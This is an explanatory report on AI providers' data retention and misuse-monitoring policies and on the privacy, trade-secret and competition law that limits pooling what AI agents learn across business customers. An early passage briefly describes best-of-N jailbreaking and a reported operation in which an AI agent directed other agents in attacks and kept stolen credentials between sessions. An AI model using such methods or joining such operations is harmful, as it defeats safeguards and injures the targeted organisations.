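Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos is limited to approved partners. The requirement affected organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR), including those that bought Claude through a cloud company. It changed little for most customers, because Anthropic already kept the conversations of consumers and of companies that used its chat products.

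Such an organisation could turn on retention for one workspace, use the new models there and keep its other work under ZDR. It could also keep using other models. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Anthropic said it would not impose a similar requirement on the latest version of Opus, another of its models.

Anthropic wanted the records to detect misuse. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. A system that checks each request and then discards it can miss the pattern. Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI, gave reporters the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks what security tools can detect. In September Anthropic described a real operation against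 about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys between sessions. These cases support the claim that some attacks spread across many sessions, but they do not show how many more of them 30 days of records would catch.

Customers objected even though Anthropic had said it would not train on the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives some of their reasons. A firm that lets another company store its sensitive data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Some firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal papers, drug-safety reports or non-public financial information, and a reviewer at Anthropic would not have the necessary clearance. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the policy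 led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their own use of the models.

Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report that the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". But OpenAI announced a week later that it expected to serve its most advanced models safely without keeping business customers' data, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

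OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, monitors records on the customer's own machines and sends OpenAI alerts without the text. It also looks for patterns across many requests, so OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that checking one request at a time was no longer enough. They differed over who should hold the records and who could read them. OpenAI also planned a version in which it stores the encrypted records itself, but only the customer has the keys that OpenAI's staff would need to read them. In both versions, the customer receives the full alert and may share more with OpenAI to appeal. OpenAI differed from Anthropic less than the announcement suggested, because OpenAI's terms still let it withdraw ZDR for particular models.

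On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which also moves the records into the customer's own cloud storage. The company had consulted more than 100 customers and talked with every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

Willing's headline described this as dropping the retention requirement. Metz is more exact in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reporting that customers must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days but may do so in their own cloud accounts. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* lists three things that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should know: where the company stores it, how long the company keeps it, and what the company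 does with it. The dispute was mainly about where the data was stored and who could read it there.

Anthropic said that it had not introduced the retention requirement in order to train on business data, and that it had never trained on such data without explicit permission. The terms are consistent with this account. They barred training on business data without permission throughout, and the new requirement did not affect consumer plans, where Anthropic could already train on many conversations. OpenAI also kept its opt-in rule.

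### What customers could use by the end of November

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* reports that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tested it privately. The beta covered Anthropic's own platform and Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Support for Microsoft Foundry was planned but not yet available, Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

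Under EFS, prompts and answers go to the customer's cloud storage, where the customer's keys encrypt them, and Anthropic deletes its temporary copies. Anthropic's monitoring software scans the stored records periodically, in 15-minute sessions. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report, called a Safety Case, that gives the category of harm and the conversation IDs but none of the text. The customer's security team reads the conversations and reports back. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the records. On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards.

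The original requirement remained. Anthropic designated Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as Covered Models on 9 November, and later that month it still listed 30-day retention as the default for all such models. The temporary ZDR offer now included Fable 5.2, but only for eligible customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic could withdraw it. A company that qualified for neither ZDR nor EFS still had to let Anthropic or its cloud provider hold the records.

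OpenAI began to roll out Private Safety Processing in September, according to the Russian article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). By late November, OpenAI's documentation included the version in which customers supply their own storage. On 25 November, the company started testing another system, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. It runs requests inside isolated hardware, with controls that outsiders can verify, so that OpenAI cannot see the text even while the model processes it. OpenAI had not published a price, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

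Both EFS and Private Inference would make pooling through the provider harder, though neither company designed them for that purpose. Under its original requirement, Anthropic would have held a month of Alder's most advanced work. It could not have trained on those records without permission, but they would have been available if Alder had later agreed. With EFS, the records are in Alder's cloud account, and Anthropic uses them only for automated safety monitoring. That rules out both training and general summaries like those Clio produces. Alder would have to hand over the records itself.

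Private Inference goes further by replacing the provider's promise not to look at customer data with hardware intended to make looking impossible. It is still an institutional limit in this report's terms, because a customer that wanted to pool could choose the ordinary service instead. But switching later would not recover earlier sessions. If Alder agreed to training in 2027, the provider could use Monday's session only if the bank had kept its own copy.

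## What privacy law lets a provider pool

Suppose Alder amends its contract so that the provider may train on its agents' work. The agents' records contain details about the bank's clients, who are not parties to the contract. Privacy law gives those clients rights that the bank cannot waive for them. This is still an institutional limit, but the provider's customers cannot remove it by agreeing among themselves.

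The European Union's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers *personal data*, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being. It does not cover company secrets as such. Alder's source code, for example, is not personal data unless it also reveals something about a person, such as the engineer who wrote it.

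### The provider's role under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Alder is the controller of its clients' records. The provider is Alder's processor when an agent uses those records to do the bank's work.

Under the *purpose limitation* principle in Article 5, a controller must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. A client who reports a missing payment to Alder gives the bank information so that it can find the money. Repairing the program that lost the payment serves nearly the same purpose, but training a model that the provider also sells to Birch serves a much more distant one. Under Article 6(4), a controller judging whether a new use is compatible must consider the link between the purposes,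 the setting in which it collected the data, the data's sensitivity and the possible consequences for the person, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about the result.

Article 28 restricts the processor more tightly, allowing it to use personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. The processor must also delete or return the data when the service ends. A processor that breaks this rule by choosing its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. If the provider trained its general model on Alder's client records without permission, it would break Article 28 and take on all the duties of a controller.

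Even if Alder gave permission, the provider would probably be a controller for the training, because the bank's instructions cover only work done for the bank, and a model sold to everyone serves the provider. The provider would then need its own legal basis, and Alder would need a lawful ground for handing over the data.

Asking every client of every bank for consent is hardly practical, so the provider would probably rely on *legitimate interest*, one of the GDPR's six legal bases. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, examined this basis in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A company that relies on it must meet three conditions:

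- The interest is lawful, precisely described and real.
- The company needs the data to pursue that interest and has no less intrusive way of doing so.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest. Regulators consider, among other things, whether those people could reasonably expect the use.

Whether the provider meets the condition about need depends on the lesson. The library fault can be described in two sentences without mentioning anyone, so the provider could hardly argue that it needs client records to pass the fix to Birch. It has a stronger argument when the lesson is a skill that nobody can write down, such as tracing failed payments, but it would still have to explain why redacted or invented records would not work as well.

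Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion and other sensitive matters. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the GDPR's ban on using such data, unless an exception applies. A client who tells Alder that she missed a payment because she was in hospital adds a sensitive item to the transcript.

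### One client's transcript, from raw text to weights

Ana Ruiz, an invented client of Alder, tells the bank's support agent that her rent of €1,140 never reached her landlord. The agent traces the loss to the faulty library. The transcript contains her name, the amount, the date and the landlord's account number.

Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a consultation draft adopted in July 2026, data is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if the person it relates to is neither identified nor identifiable. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. The same data can be anonymous for one organisation but not for another, because one may be able to identify a person whom the other cannot.

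The raw transcript is personal data because it names Ruiz. Suppose Alder's software replaces her name with "client 4071" before sending the text to the provider. Alder keeps the key, so it can still identify her. The EDPB judges whether a processor's data is personal from the controller's perspective, so the coded transcript remains personal data for the provider while it works for Alder. Otherwise, controllers could avoid the law by outsourcing their processing.

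Whether data is anonymous for an independent recipient depends on whether that recipient could identify the people in it. The guidelines give the example of a hospital that sends extracts from patient records to a research institute, which decides for itself how to use them. The extracts can be anonymous for the institute even though the hospital could identify the patients.

The provider might therefore try to receive coded transcripts as an independent company and train on them. A Court of Justice ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, makes this harder to do without the clients' knowledge. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had passed coded comments to an outside firm. It argued that it did not have to tell the commenters about the firm, because the firm could not identify them. The court disagreed, because the duty to inform people arises when the controller collects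 their data, and the agency could identify the commenters at that point. By the same reasoning, Alder would have to tell its clients that the provider receives their transcripts, even if they are coded.

Removing a name does not always make data anonymous either. In another example from the guidelines, many people on a street wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both. An exact sum, a date and a complaint about rent could together single out Ruiz in the same way. The EDPB proposes checking whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link it with other data or infer something about the person. Data that passes all three checks is safely anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis.

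Pooling between banks adds the risk that another bank could identify the customer. If Ruiz's landlord has an account at Birch, Birch can see from its records whose rent of €1,140 arrived late, so the coded transcript would be personal data for Birch. If the provider was reasonably likely to pass it to Birch, the transcript would indirectly become personal data for the provider too, even though the provider could not identify Ruiz by itself.

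A promise by Birch not to identify anyone would not be enough. The EDPB accepts that a legal prohibition can make identification so unlikely that a company may disregard the possibility, provided that people obey the prohibition. It gives less weight to a contractual ban, which the parties can revise or ignore, so contract terms can only supplement technical protection.

Redaction must also work for everyone in a dataset. If some records still identify people and the company does not handle those records separately, the GDPR applies to the whole set. A filter that succeeded on 99.9% of a million transcripts would leave 1,000 in which somebody was identifiable. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. This is hardest with detailed records about individuals, which support transcripts usually are.

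The lesson about the library avoids these difficulties. Neither of its two sentences relates to Ruiz, so the answer to the first question is no.

Other technical lessons are less clear, because information can relate to a person through its purpose or effect as well as its content. A car's service record can become personal data if a garage uses it to judge a mechanic's productivity. A note that one engineer's update introduced the fault into Alder's program could likewise relate to that engineer, especially if managers used it to assess performance.

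It also matters who extracts the lesson. If Alder has its agent write the two sentences as part of the repair, the provider processes Ruiz's data on the bank's instructions, and the GDPR places no limit on where the sentences go next. But if the provider searches stored transcripts for lessons to give other customers, it uses personal data for its own purpose before the anonymous lesson exists. It would need Alder's agreement and a legal basis for the search, even if the search produced the same two sentences. The same requirements would apply if the provider redacted transcripts for its own training.

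### Whether trained weights are personal data

The European Data Protection Board concluded in a 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. The weights don't store people's records as files, but training can leave information about people in them in mathematical form, and researchers have extracted such information from some models.

A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody could extract personal data about any person whose data went into it, either directly from the weights or by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident. Some models fail this test by design, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. Regulators have to decide on other models case by case.

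A provider that claims its model is anonymous has to provide evidence. Regulators may examine how it chose and filtered the training data, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one person's data. They may also look at the results of simulated attacks, although a model that withstands known attacks could still be vulnerable to new ones. They may demand more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's own staff can use. If the provider's documents do not show that its measures worked, regulators can find that it failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

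Ruiz's transcript would be a tiny part of the training data, so the model would be less likely to reproduce her details. But providers that want AI to learn on the job are looking for ways for it to learn more from each session. A method that made the model remember Alder's fix after one session might also make it remember whose rent went missing.

The EDPB distinguishes three situations in which a provider has already trained a model unlawfully, as it might have on Ruiz's transcript. If the model retains personal data and the same company keeps using it, regulators must decide how far the original breach affects the later use. If another company deploys such a model, it should first carry out an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. A bank like Birch might therefore have to ask where its provider's training data came from, especially if a court or regulator had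 already found a breach.

The result is different if the provider makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. If running the model then involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach should not make later use unlawful. Birch might therefore lawfully use a general skill the model learned from Alder's clients, though regulators could still punish the provider for the unlawful training.

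### The proposed change to the GDPR for AI

The European Commission wants to make it easier to use personal data for AI. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One new article, originally numbered 88c, would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest when they develop and operate AI.

European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* traces the article through the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate. A compromise text kept the article in February 2026, but in May the Council's presidency moved it to a recital, part of a law's explanatory introduction. The Irish presidency restored it in September as Article 88 bis, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October.

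Critics disagree with the Council about how much the article would change. The privacy group noyb argues that companies using personal data for AI would benefit from a presumption that their interest prevails, as The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports. Its founder, Max Schrems, called the safeguards in the September draft a "decoration", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

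However, according to TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI*, the agreed text specifies that developing or operating an AI system is not a legitimate interest in itself. A company would still have to explain why it needs the data and weigh the effect on people, so noyb's reading looks too broad. The European Law Blog piece objects more narrowly that lawmakers would settle in advance part of what each company should have to prove for its own case. A provider could cite the new article to argue that its interest is legitimate, and a regulator might then find it harder to object.

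The Commission proposed giving people an unconditional right to object to the use of their data for AI, while the Council's version relies on the GDPR's weaker, ordinary right to object.

The Commission also wanted to write into the definition of personal data that the same information can be personal for one organisation but not for another. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* warns that companies along a supply chain could then escape their duties by each claiming it could not identify anyone. The Council would keep the present definition and add an Article 25a on coded data. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), this reflects the *SRB* ruling, and coded data could still be personal for the controller and its processors. So Alder's coded transcripts would probably remain personal data for the provider.

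A processor would still have to follow its customer's instructions, because Article 88 bis concerns the legal basis on which a controller acts. The change would help providers most with individual accounts, where they already decide how to use the data, and much less with records they hold on behalf of banks.

The GDPR has not yet changed. A joint draft report by two European Parliament committees largely kept the safeguards from an earlier parliamentary draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted on 24 November that negotiations with the Council could begin only after Parliament adopted its position.

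### Health records in the United States

The United States has separate privacy laws for particular kinds of data and no general federal law like the GDPR. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs many health records. Suppose that Cedar, an invented American hospital, uses agents from Alder's provider to handle referrals. The provider is Cedar's *business associate*, meaning a company that handles identifiable patient data for a hospital, clinic or insurer.

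A business associate may use patient data only as its contract or the law allows. The contract generally cannot permit anything HIPAA would forbid the hospital to do. But it may let the business associate use the data for its own management and administration, and for *data aggregation*, which means combining several hospitals' data to analyse how those hospitals operate.

Data aggregation is therefore a lawful form of pooling. With permission from Cedar and a rival hospital, the provider could compare their referral errors and tell both how to reduce them. But the analysis must concern the operations of the hospitals that supplied the data, so data aggregation does not easily cover training a general model that the provider also sells to banks. HIPAA's rules do not make clear whether improving the provider's own product counts as "management".

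De-identified data gives the provider more freedom, because HIPAA does not restrict its use. The rules allow two methods:

- *Safe harbour* requires the removal of 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, most details of addresses and any date about the patient more exact than a year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.
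- *Expert determination* requires a qualified expert to conclude that the risk of identification is very small, and to document the reasons.

The provider may de-identify Cedar's records for its own use only if the contract permits it. HIPAA then lets the provider train on the de-identified records without asking patients.

Safe harbour is largely a checklist, which makes it easier to apply than the GDPR's test but less sensitive to unusual details. A transcript might describe a patient with a rare disease who survived a widely reported train crash. The transcript could pass the checklist if nobody at Cedar knew those facts identified the patient, even though a journalist might soon discover the name. EU law can take such a journalist into account. In *OC v Commission*, the Court of Justice considered what investigative journalists could find out from a press release.

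### Quiet changes and deleted models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in many industries, including broken privacy promises. The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), a February blog post, warned that a company may break the law if it starts training AI on consumers' data and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024) infers that updating a privacy policy may not by itself give people enough notice.

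The FTC's position is older than modern AI. Two decades earlier, it had charged Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading course, with changing its privacy policy so it could share customers' data without telling them or getting their consent (Security Boulevard, *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data*, 2024).

The warning still allows a company to change its terms openly, as GitHub did in 2026, and apply them to data it collects afterwards. The 2024 post is also non-binding guidance, and it concerns consumers. A bank whose provider secretly changed its terms would probably rely first on its contract.

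The FTC has also made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained or used data. Under a 2021 settlement, the photo-app company Everalbum had to delete face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms derived from data its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

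Such orders make pooling through weights riskier. Thousands of customers could lose the shared model if the provider had trained it on Alder's records, whereas a deletion order would affect one customer if the provider had used them only to fine-tune a separate version for that bank. The operator of a shared memory could delete the offending note. But neither settlement involved a model that thousands of businesses depended on, and the FTC might choose a milder remedy for one.

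### Where caution goes further than the law

The GDPR forbids the provider from using the identifiable client records it holds for Alder to train models for its own purposes unless the bank agrees and there is a legal basis. In their contracts, providers go much further than privacy law requires. They promise not to train on any of a business customer's content, including source code and test results that mention nobody.

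Companies may also treat anonymous data as personal because the analysis is simpler. The EDPB offers them a *contextual approach*, in which they work out what each recipient could discover, and a *simplified approach*, in which they ignore differences between recipients. The simplified approach is more convenient but can go beyond what the law demands. The operator of a shared memory with thousands of readers might well prefer this approach and reject notes that it could lawfully have accepted.

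Caution also makes commercial sense for Alder. Fines for the most serious GDPR breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Other companies get most of the benefit when a lesson is shared, so even a small risk may lead the bank's lawyers to refuse.

The table gives some invented lessons that Alder's agents might record.

| Lesson | Is it personal data? | What the GDPR means for sharing it |
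|---|---|---|
| A public software library reports success after losing a record | No | No restriction |
| Retrying failed payments in a certain order clears a backlog faster | No | No restriction, though Alder may want to keep the method secret |
| Older clients often abandon the loan form on its third page | Not if the group is large enough to hide individuals | Usually no restriction |
| Client 4071 always disputes late fees, so waive them at once | Yes, at least for Alder and its processors | Alder needs a legal basis and a compatible purpose |
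| A named person's account is receiving stolen money | Yes | Alder needs a legal basis, however useful the warning would be to Birch |

Agents that write and repair software probably learn many lessons like the first two, while agents that serve bank clients or patients more often learn about particular people. Privacy law therefore limits pooling much more in some kinds of work than in others. It does not require Alder to withhold its method for clearing a backlog, but the bank may still not want Birch to have it.

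## Trade secrets, competition law and customers' reasons to refuse

Privacy law allows Alder, a bank, to share the order in which its agents retry failed payments. But that order lets Alder's clients get their money sooner than Birch's, and Alder would lose this advantage if Birch's agents learned the order. Removing names wouldn't protect the advantage, because the value is in the method.

### When a lesson is a trade secret

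American federal law protects business methods as well as formulas and code. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret if it meets two conditions:

- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

Before 2016 the second condition referred to what the public knew. It now refers to people who could profit from the information, such as rival banks. The retry order probably qualifies. The fault in the payments library is a weaker candidate, since anyone who uses the library can run the same tests.

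Birch may lawfully work out the retry order itself, by independent discovery or reverse engineering. Agents with identical weights may well arrive at the same method, so Alder's advantage could be short-lived.

Alder would have a stronger case if the provider had a duty to keep the method secret and passed it to Birch anyway. Birch could be liable too, but only if it knew, or had reason to know, where the method came from. If the method reached Birch through a new model's weights, Birch would probably not know its origin, and Alder would struggle to prove that its agents' work was the source.

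The notes Alder's agents keep between jobs may also be trade secrets. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI?* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, argues that prompts and AI workflows can qualify if secrecy makes them valuable and the company protects them. Organised collections that contain a company's know-how are more likely to qualify than one-off prompts. A year of agents' notes on tracing failed payments closely resembles such a collection, so Alder may have the most reason to withhold the files that would be most useful to a shared memory.

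### How sharing prompts affects secrecy

Alder cannot use the provider's model without sending it text, and disclosing a trade secret to an outsider can end its protection. Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, accused OpenAI of taking frameworks for AI systems that she had developed with ChatGPT. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the claim in its January 2026 *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* because she had not described any measures to keep the frameworks secret and had disclosed them to a company that owed her no duty of confidentiality. Trinidad argued that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output, but the court held that owning information does not make it secret.

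A month later, a New York court reached a similar view of confidentiality in a criminal case, *United States v. Heppner*. The defendant claimed that his conversations with Claude were privileged, like a client's conversations with a lawyer. According to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026), the court disagreed partly because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on the conversations and disclose them to others.

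Alder can learn little from either case about its business contract. Trinidad alleged no precautions, *Heppner* was about legal privilege, and both involved public AI services. IPWatchdog compares a business licence that bars training and disclosure to a non-disclosure agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure. But it expects courts to also look at other precautions, such as who may use the AI and whether staff know what they may type into it. Even zero data retention (ZDR) leaves room for dispute, because the provider may keep some data to monitor abuse.

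If Alder let the provider train on its agents' work, it could therefore weaken its trade secret protection as well as give away what the agents had learned. Ropes & Gray list a ban on training among the contract terms that reduce the risk to trade secrets, along with limits on human review and rights to deletion and audit. A bank that gave up the ban would give future opponents an argument that it had not guarded its methods. Alder's lawyers might refuse for that reason even if its engineers saw no harm in sharing.

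### RealPage and the supplier that learned from rivals

Alder and Birch could avoid a trade-secret dispute by agreeing to share, but if they are competitors, the agreement itself can be illegal. Competition law is therefore an institutional limit that customers cannot remove by consenting to pool, and their consent may even be used as evidence against them.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. It collected nonpublic data, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and two of its products used this data to recommend rents to competing landlords. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property managers to the case. It alleged that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information and align their prices. Each landlord received recommendations that drew on the others' data, so landlords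 did not need to read one another's records.

The department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that it sets different rules for *runtime operation*, when the software recommends a rent for a particular property, and for *model training*:

- At runtime, the software may generally use only public data and the property owner's own data. In one exception, a building with too little history may borrow data from another owner's building in a different local market.
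- In training, RealPage may use landlords' non-public data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in force.
- RealPage may not train on rents themselves, except for a model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer.
- Existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas. New models trained on non-public data may not distinguish between parts of the country at all.
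- A monitor checks RealPage's compliance for three years, which the department may extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department may end it after four.

For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of runtime data is whatever an agent reads in its context, including notes from a shared memory. Similar rules for banks would block the fastest route between Alder and Birch and allow the slowest, with an extra year's delay. The delay makes sense for rents because competitors could use current rents to coordinate, but two banks can't use a software bug to fix prices, whether the bug is new or a year old.

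The terms are not a general rule for AI. The Justice Department states that limits on non-public data require an analysis of the particular industry and facts. In July 2026 it proposed stricter limits for the property manager Willow Bridge's own pricing software. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would bar Willow Bridge from pooling rents, discounts or occupancy rates from different owners' properties, even for training and however old the data is. The document also treats the RealPage judgment as not yet entered by the court.

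In *Closing Costs*, Fisher (2026) supports the department's aim of ending the exchange of sensitive data but questions whether the RealPage settlement will achieve it. The states that had sued alongside the department did not join the settlement, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Private lawsuits have also made pooling expensive. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court approved class settlements with landlords in October. According to Realtid's Swedish report, *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, the 41 companies deny breaking the law and the case against RealPage continues. The settlements do not determine whether the pooling was illegal.

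American courts have treated shared data differently in different cases. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* compares two 2025 cases from the same Illinois district. In one, plaintiffs claimed that mobile-home companies had fixed rents through Datacomp, which allegedly distributed detailed, confidential price data. A judge dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs did not allege that Datacomp recommended prices. In the other, the court let a case proceed over health insurers' common use of MultiPlan, which benchmarks payments to out-of-network doctors. An AI agent acts on what it has learned, so it is closer to a tool that recommends than to a database.

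### Competition law beyond prices

Rivals must be careful about sharing commercially sensitive information, which in the EU includes costs, capacity, customers and business strategy as well as prices, according to Crowell & Moring's *When Talking Things Through Is the Problem, Not the Solution*. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The New Horizontal Guidelines* says competitors can exchange this information indirectly through a service provider or a shared algorithm. Steptoe's *Antitrust and AI Agreements Beyond Price Fixing* warns that a shared AI model could act as a "hub" whose answers reveal parts of rivals' strategies.

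A 2026 contribution published by the OECD notes that EU guidance covers both raw data and data already processed into meaningful information. The provider therefore could not avoid the rules just by summarising Alder's sessions. The contribution also warns that companies that share information may shut others out of the market, which is a separate danger from collusion. If the ten largest banks pooled their agents' lessons and excluded smaller banks, they might face that objection even if the lessons had nothing to do with prices.

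The risk therefore depends on which lesson is shared. The warning about the payments library is about a public product, so sharing it should raise little concern. The retry order is a working method, and pooling it could give both banks' clients better service. A note that Alder waives fees for clients who threaten to leave would reveal its strategy and help Birch match it. Agents' notes can easily mix all three, so a provider that pools them would have to filter out strategy as well as names.

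The Justice Department has made clear that language models get no exemption from competition law. Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code* reports that one of its officials told companies to expect questions if their pricing systems need competitors' confidential inputs to work. In early 2026, the department and the FTC also held a public inquiry on possible new guidance for collaboration among competitors. Abbott (2026) addressed the inquiry in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*.

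Some software vendors already restrict the flow of data between competing users rather than wait for clear rules, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Authorities Rethink Coordination for the Digital Age*. A cautious AI provider might do the same and let lessons pass between a bank and a hospital but not between two banks. That rule would stop many of the most useful exchanges, because competitors do similar work.

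### Ten banks and a pool of lessons

Even where the law permits sharing, each bank may prefer to let the others do it. Suppose Alder, Birch and eight other banks use the same provider. When a bank contributes its agents' lessons, each of the other nine gains €0.2 million a year. Contributing costs the bank €1 million, mostly because its rivals catch up and partly because lawyers and engineers must review what it shares.

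If *k* of the other banks contribute, a bank's annual gain in millions of euros is

- 0.2*k* − 1 if it contributes;
- 0.2*k* if it withholds.

If all ten banks contribute, each gains €0.8 million, but a bank that withholds while the other nine contribute gains €1.8 million. Withholding earns a bank €1 million more whatever the others do, so a bank that considers only its own profit withholds. If all ten reason this way, none gains anything. Economists call this a public goods problem.

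The provider can change the result by giving contributors a discount, offering pooled lessons only to banks that contribute (reciprocity), or withholding its best model from banks that refuse. The table assumes a discount of €1.2 million and a best model worth €1.5 million a year more to a bank than the next best choice. A bank that loses access to the best model also loses the pooled lessons.

| Provider's rule | Nine others contribute: bank contributes / withholds | No others contribute: bank contributes / withholds |
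|---|---|---|
| No inducement | +0.8 / +1.8 | −1.0 / 0 |
| Discount of €1.2 million | +2.0 / +1.8 | +0.2 / 0 |
| Reciprocity | +0.8 / 0 | −1.0 / 0 |
| Exclusion from the best model | +0.8 / −1.5 | −1.0 / −1.5 |

The discount makes contributing worthwhile for every bank, whatever the others do. It costs the provider €12 million a year, but the provider could recover this by charging more for the improved model. If it raised every bank's price by €1.5 million, a bank that contributed would still be €0.5 million better off than without the pool, while one that withheld would be only €0.3 million better off.

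Reciprocity costs the provider nothing, but the pool can fail to start. A bank gains from joining only if at least six others contribute, so each bank may wait for others to join first. Members would also knowingly rely on one another's non-public information, which could support an accusation of collusion if the information were commercially sensitive.

Excluding customers that refuse to share works only while the provider's model is much better than its competitors' models. If a competitor offered a model worth only €0.3 million a year less and did not require sharing, Alder would contribute only if at least four other banks did.

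Real banks also differ, and sharing costs the best ones the most. Suppose that under reciprocity Alder's lessons account for half of the €1.8 million that each other bank receives, and that sharing them costs Alder €3 million. Alder would leave, since it can't get that much back. The other banks would then each receive €0.9 million for a contribution that costs €1 million, so they would leave too.

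These invented figures apply to lessons that give a bank an advantage. Reporting the library fault would take Alder perhaps an hour of review and give away almost no advantage, so a small reward, or an engineer's goodwill, might be enough to persuade it. To get the retry order, the provider would have to offer something substantial. A hospital such as Cedar loses nothing when Alder improves, so companies in different industries should give up less by sharing, though they would also have less to teach one another.

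### Subsidies, exclusion and lock-in

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel predicts that if real work becomes the main way models improve, AI companies may subsidise customers who allow training on their sessions, especially for difficult and economically important work. He compares this to Google giving away search. He also suggests that the companies might withhold their best models from businesses that refuse to allow training.

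He also predicts that customers will fear *lock-in*, where leaving a provider becomes so difficult that they have to accept its terms. Today, a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. Once an AI improves with every session at a company, changing providers would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience and training a replacement. Patel expects providers to charge locked-in customers much higher prices.

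Alder should therefore consider later prices as well as the first year's discount. If retraining another provider's AI would cost the bank €3 million, its current provider could raise its charges by nearly that much in total before Alder had reason to leave. A discount of €1.2 million would be a bad bargain unless the contract limited later prices or let Alder take its agents' experience to another provider.

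Lock-in does not require pooling, however. The provider could give Alder its own version of the weights, which would learn only from Alder's work. Alder would keep its methods from Birch but still find it hard to leave. Patel thinks merging many customers' updates into a shared model may be harder than updating one customer's weights. Separate weights are cheap to run only when they are heavily used, so large banks could afford their own, while small ones would depend more on a shared model.

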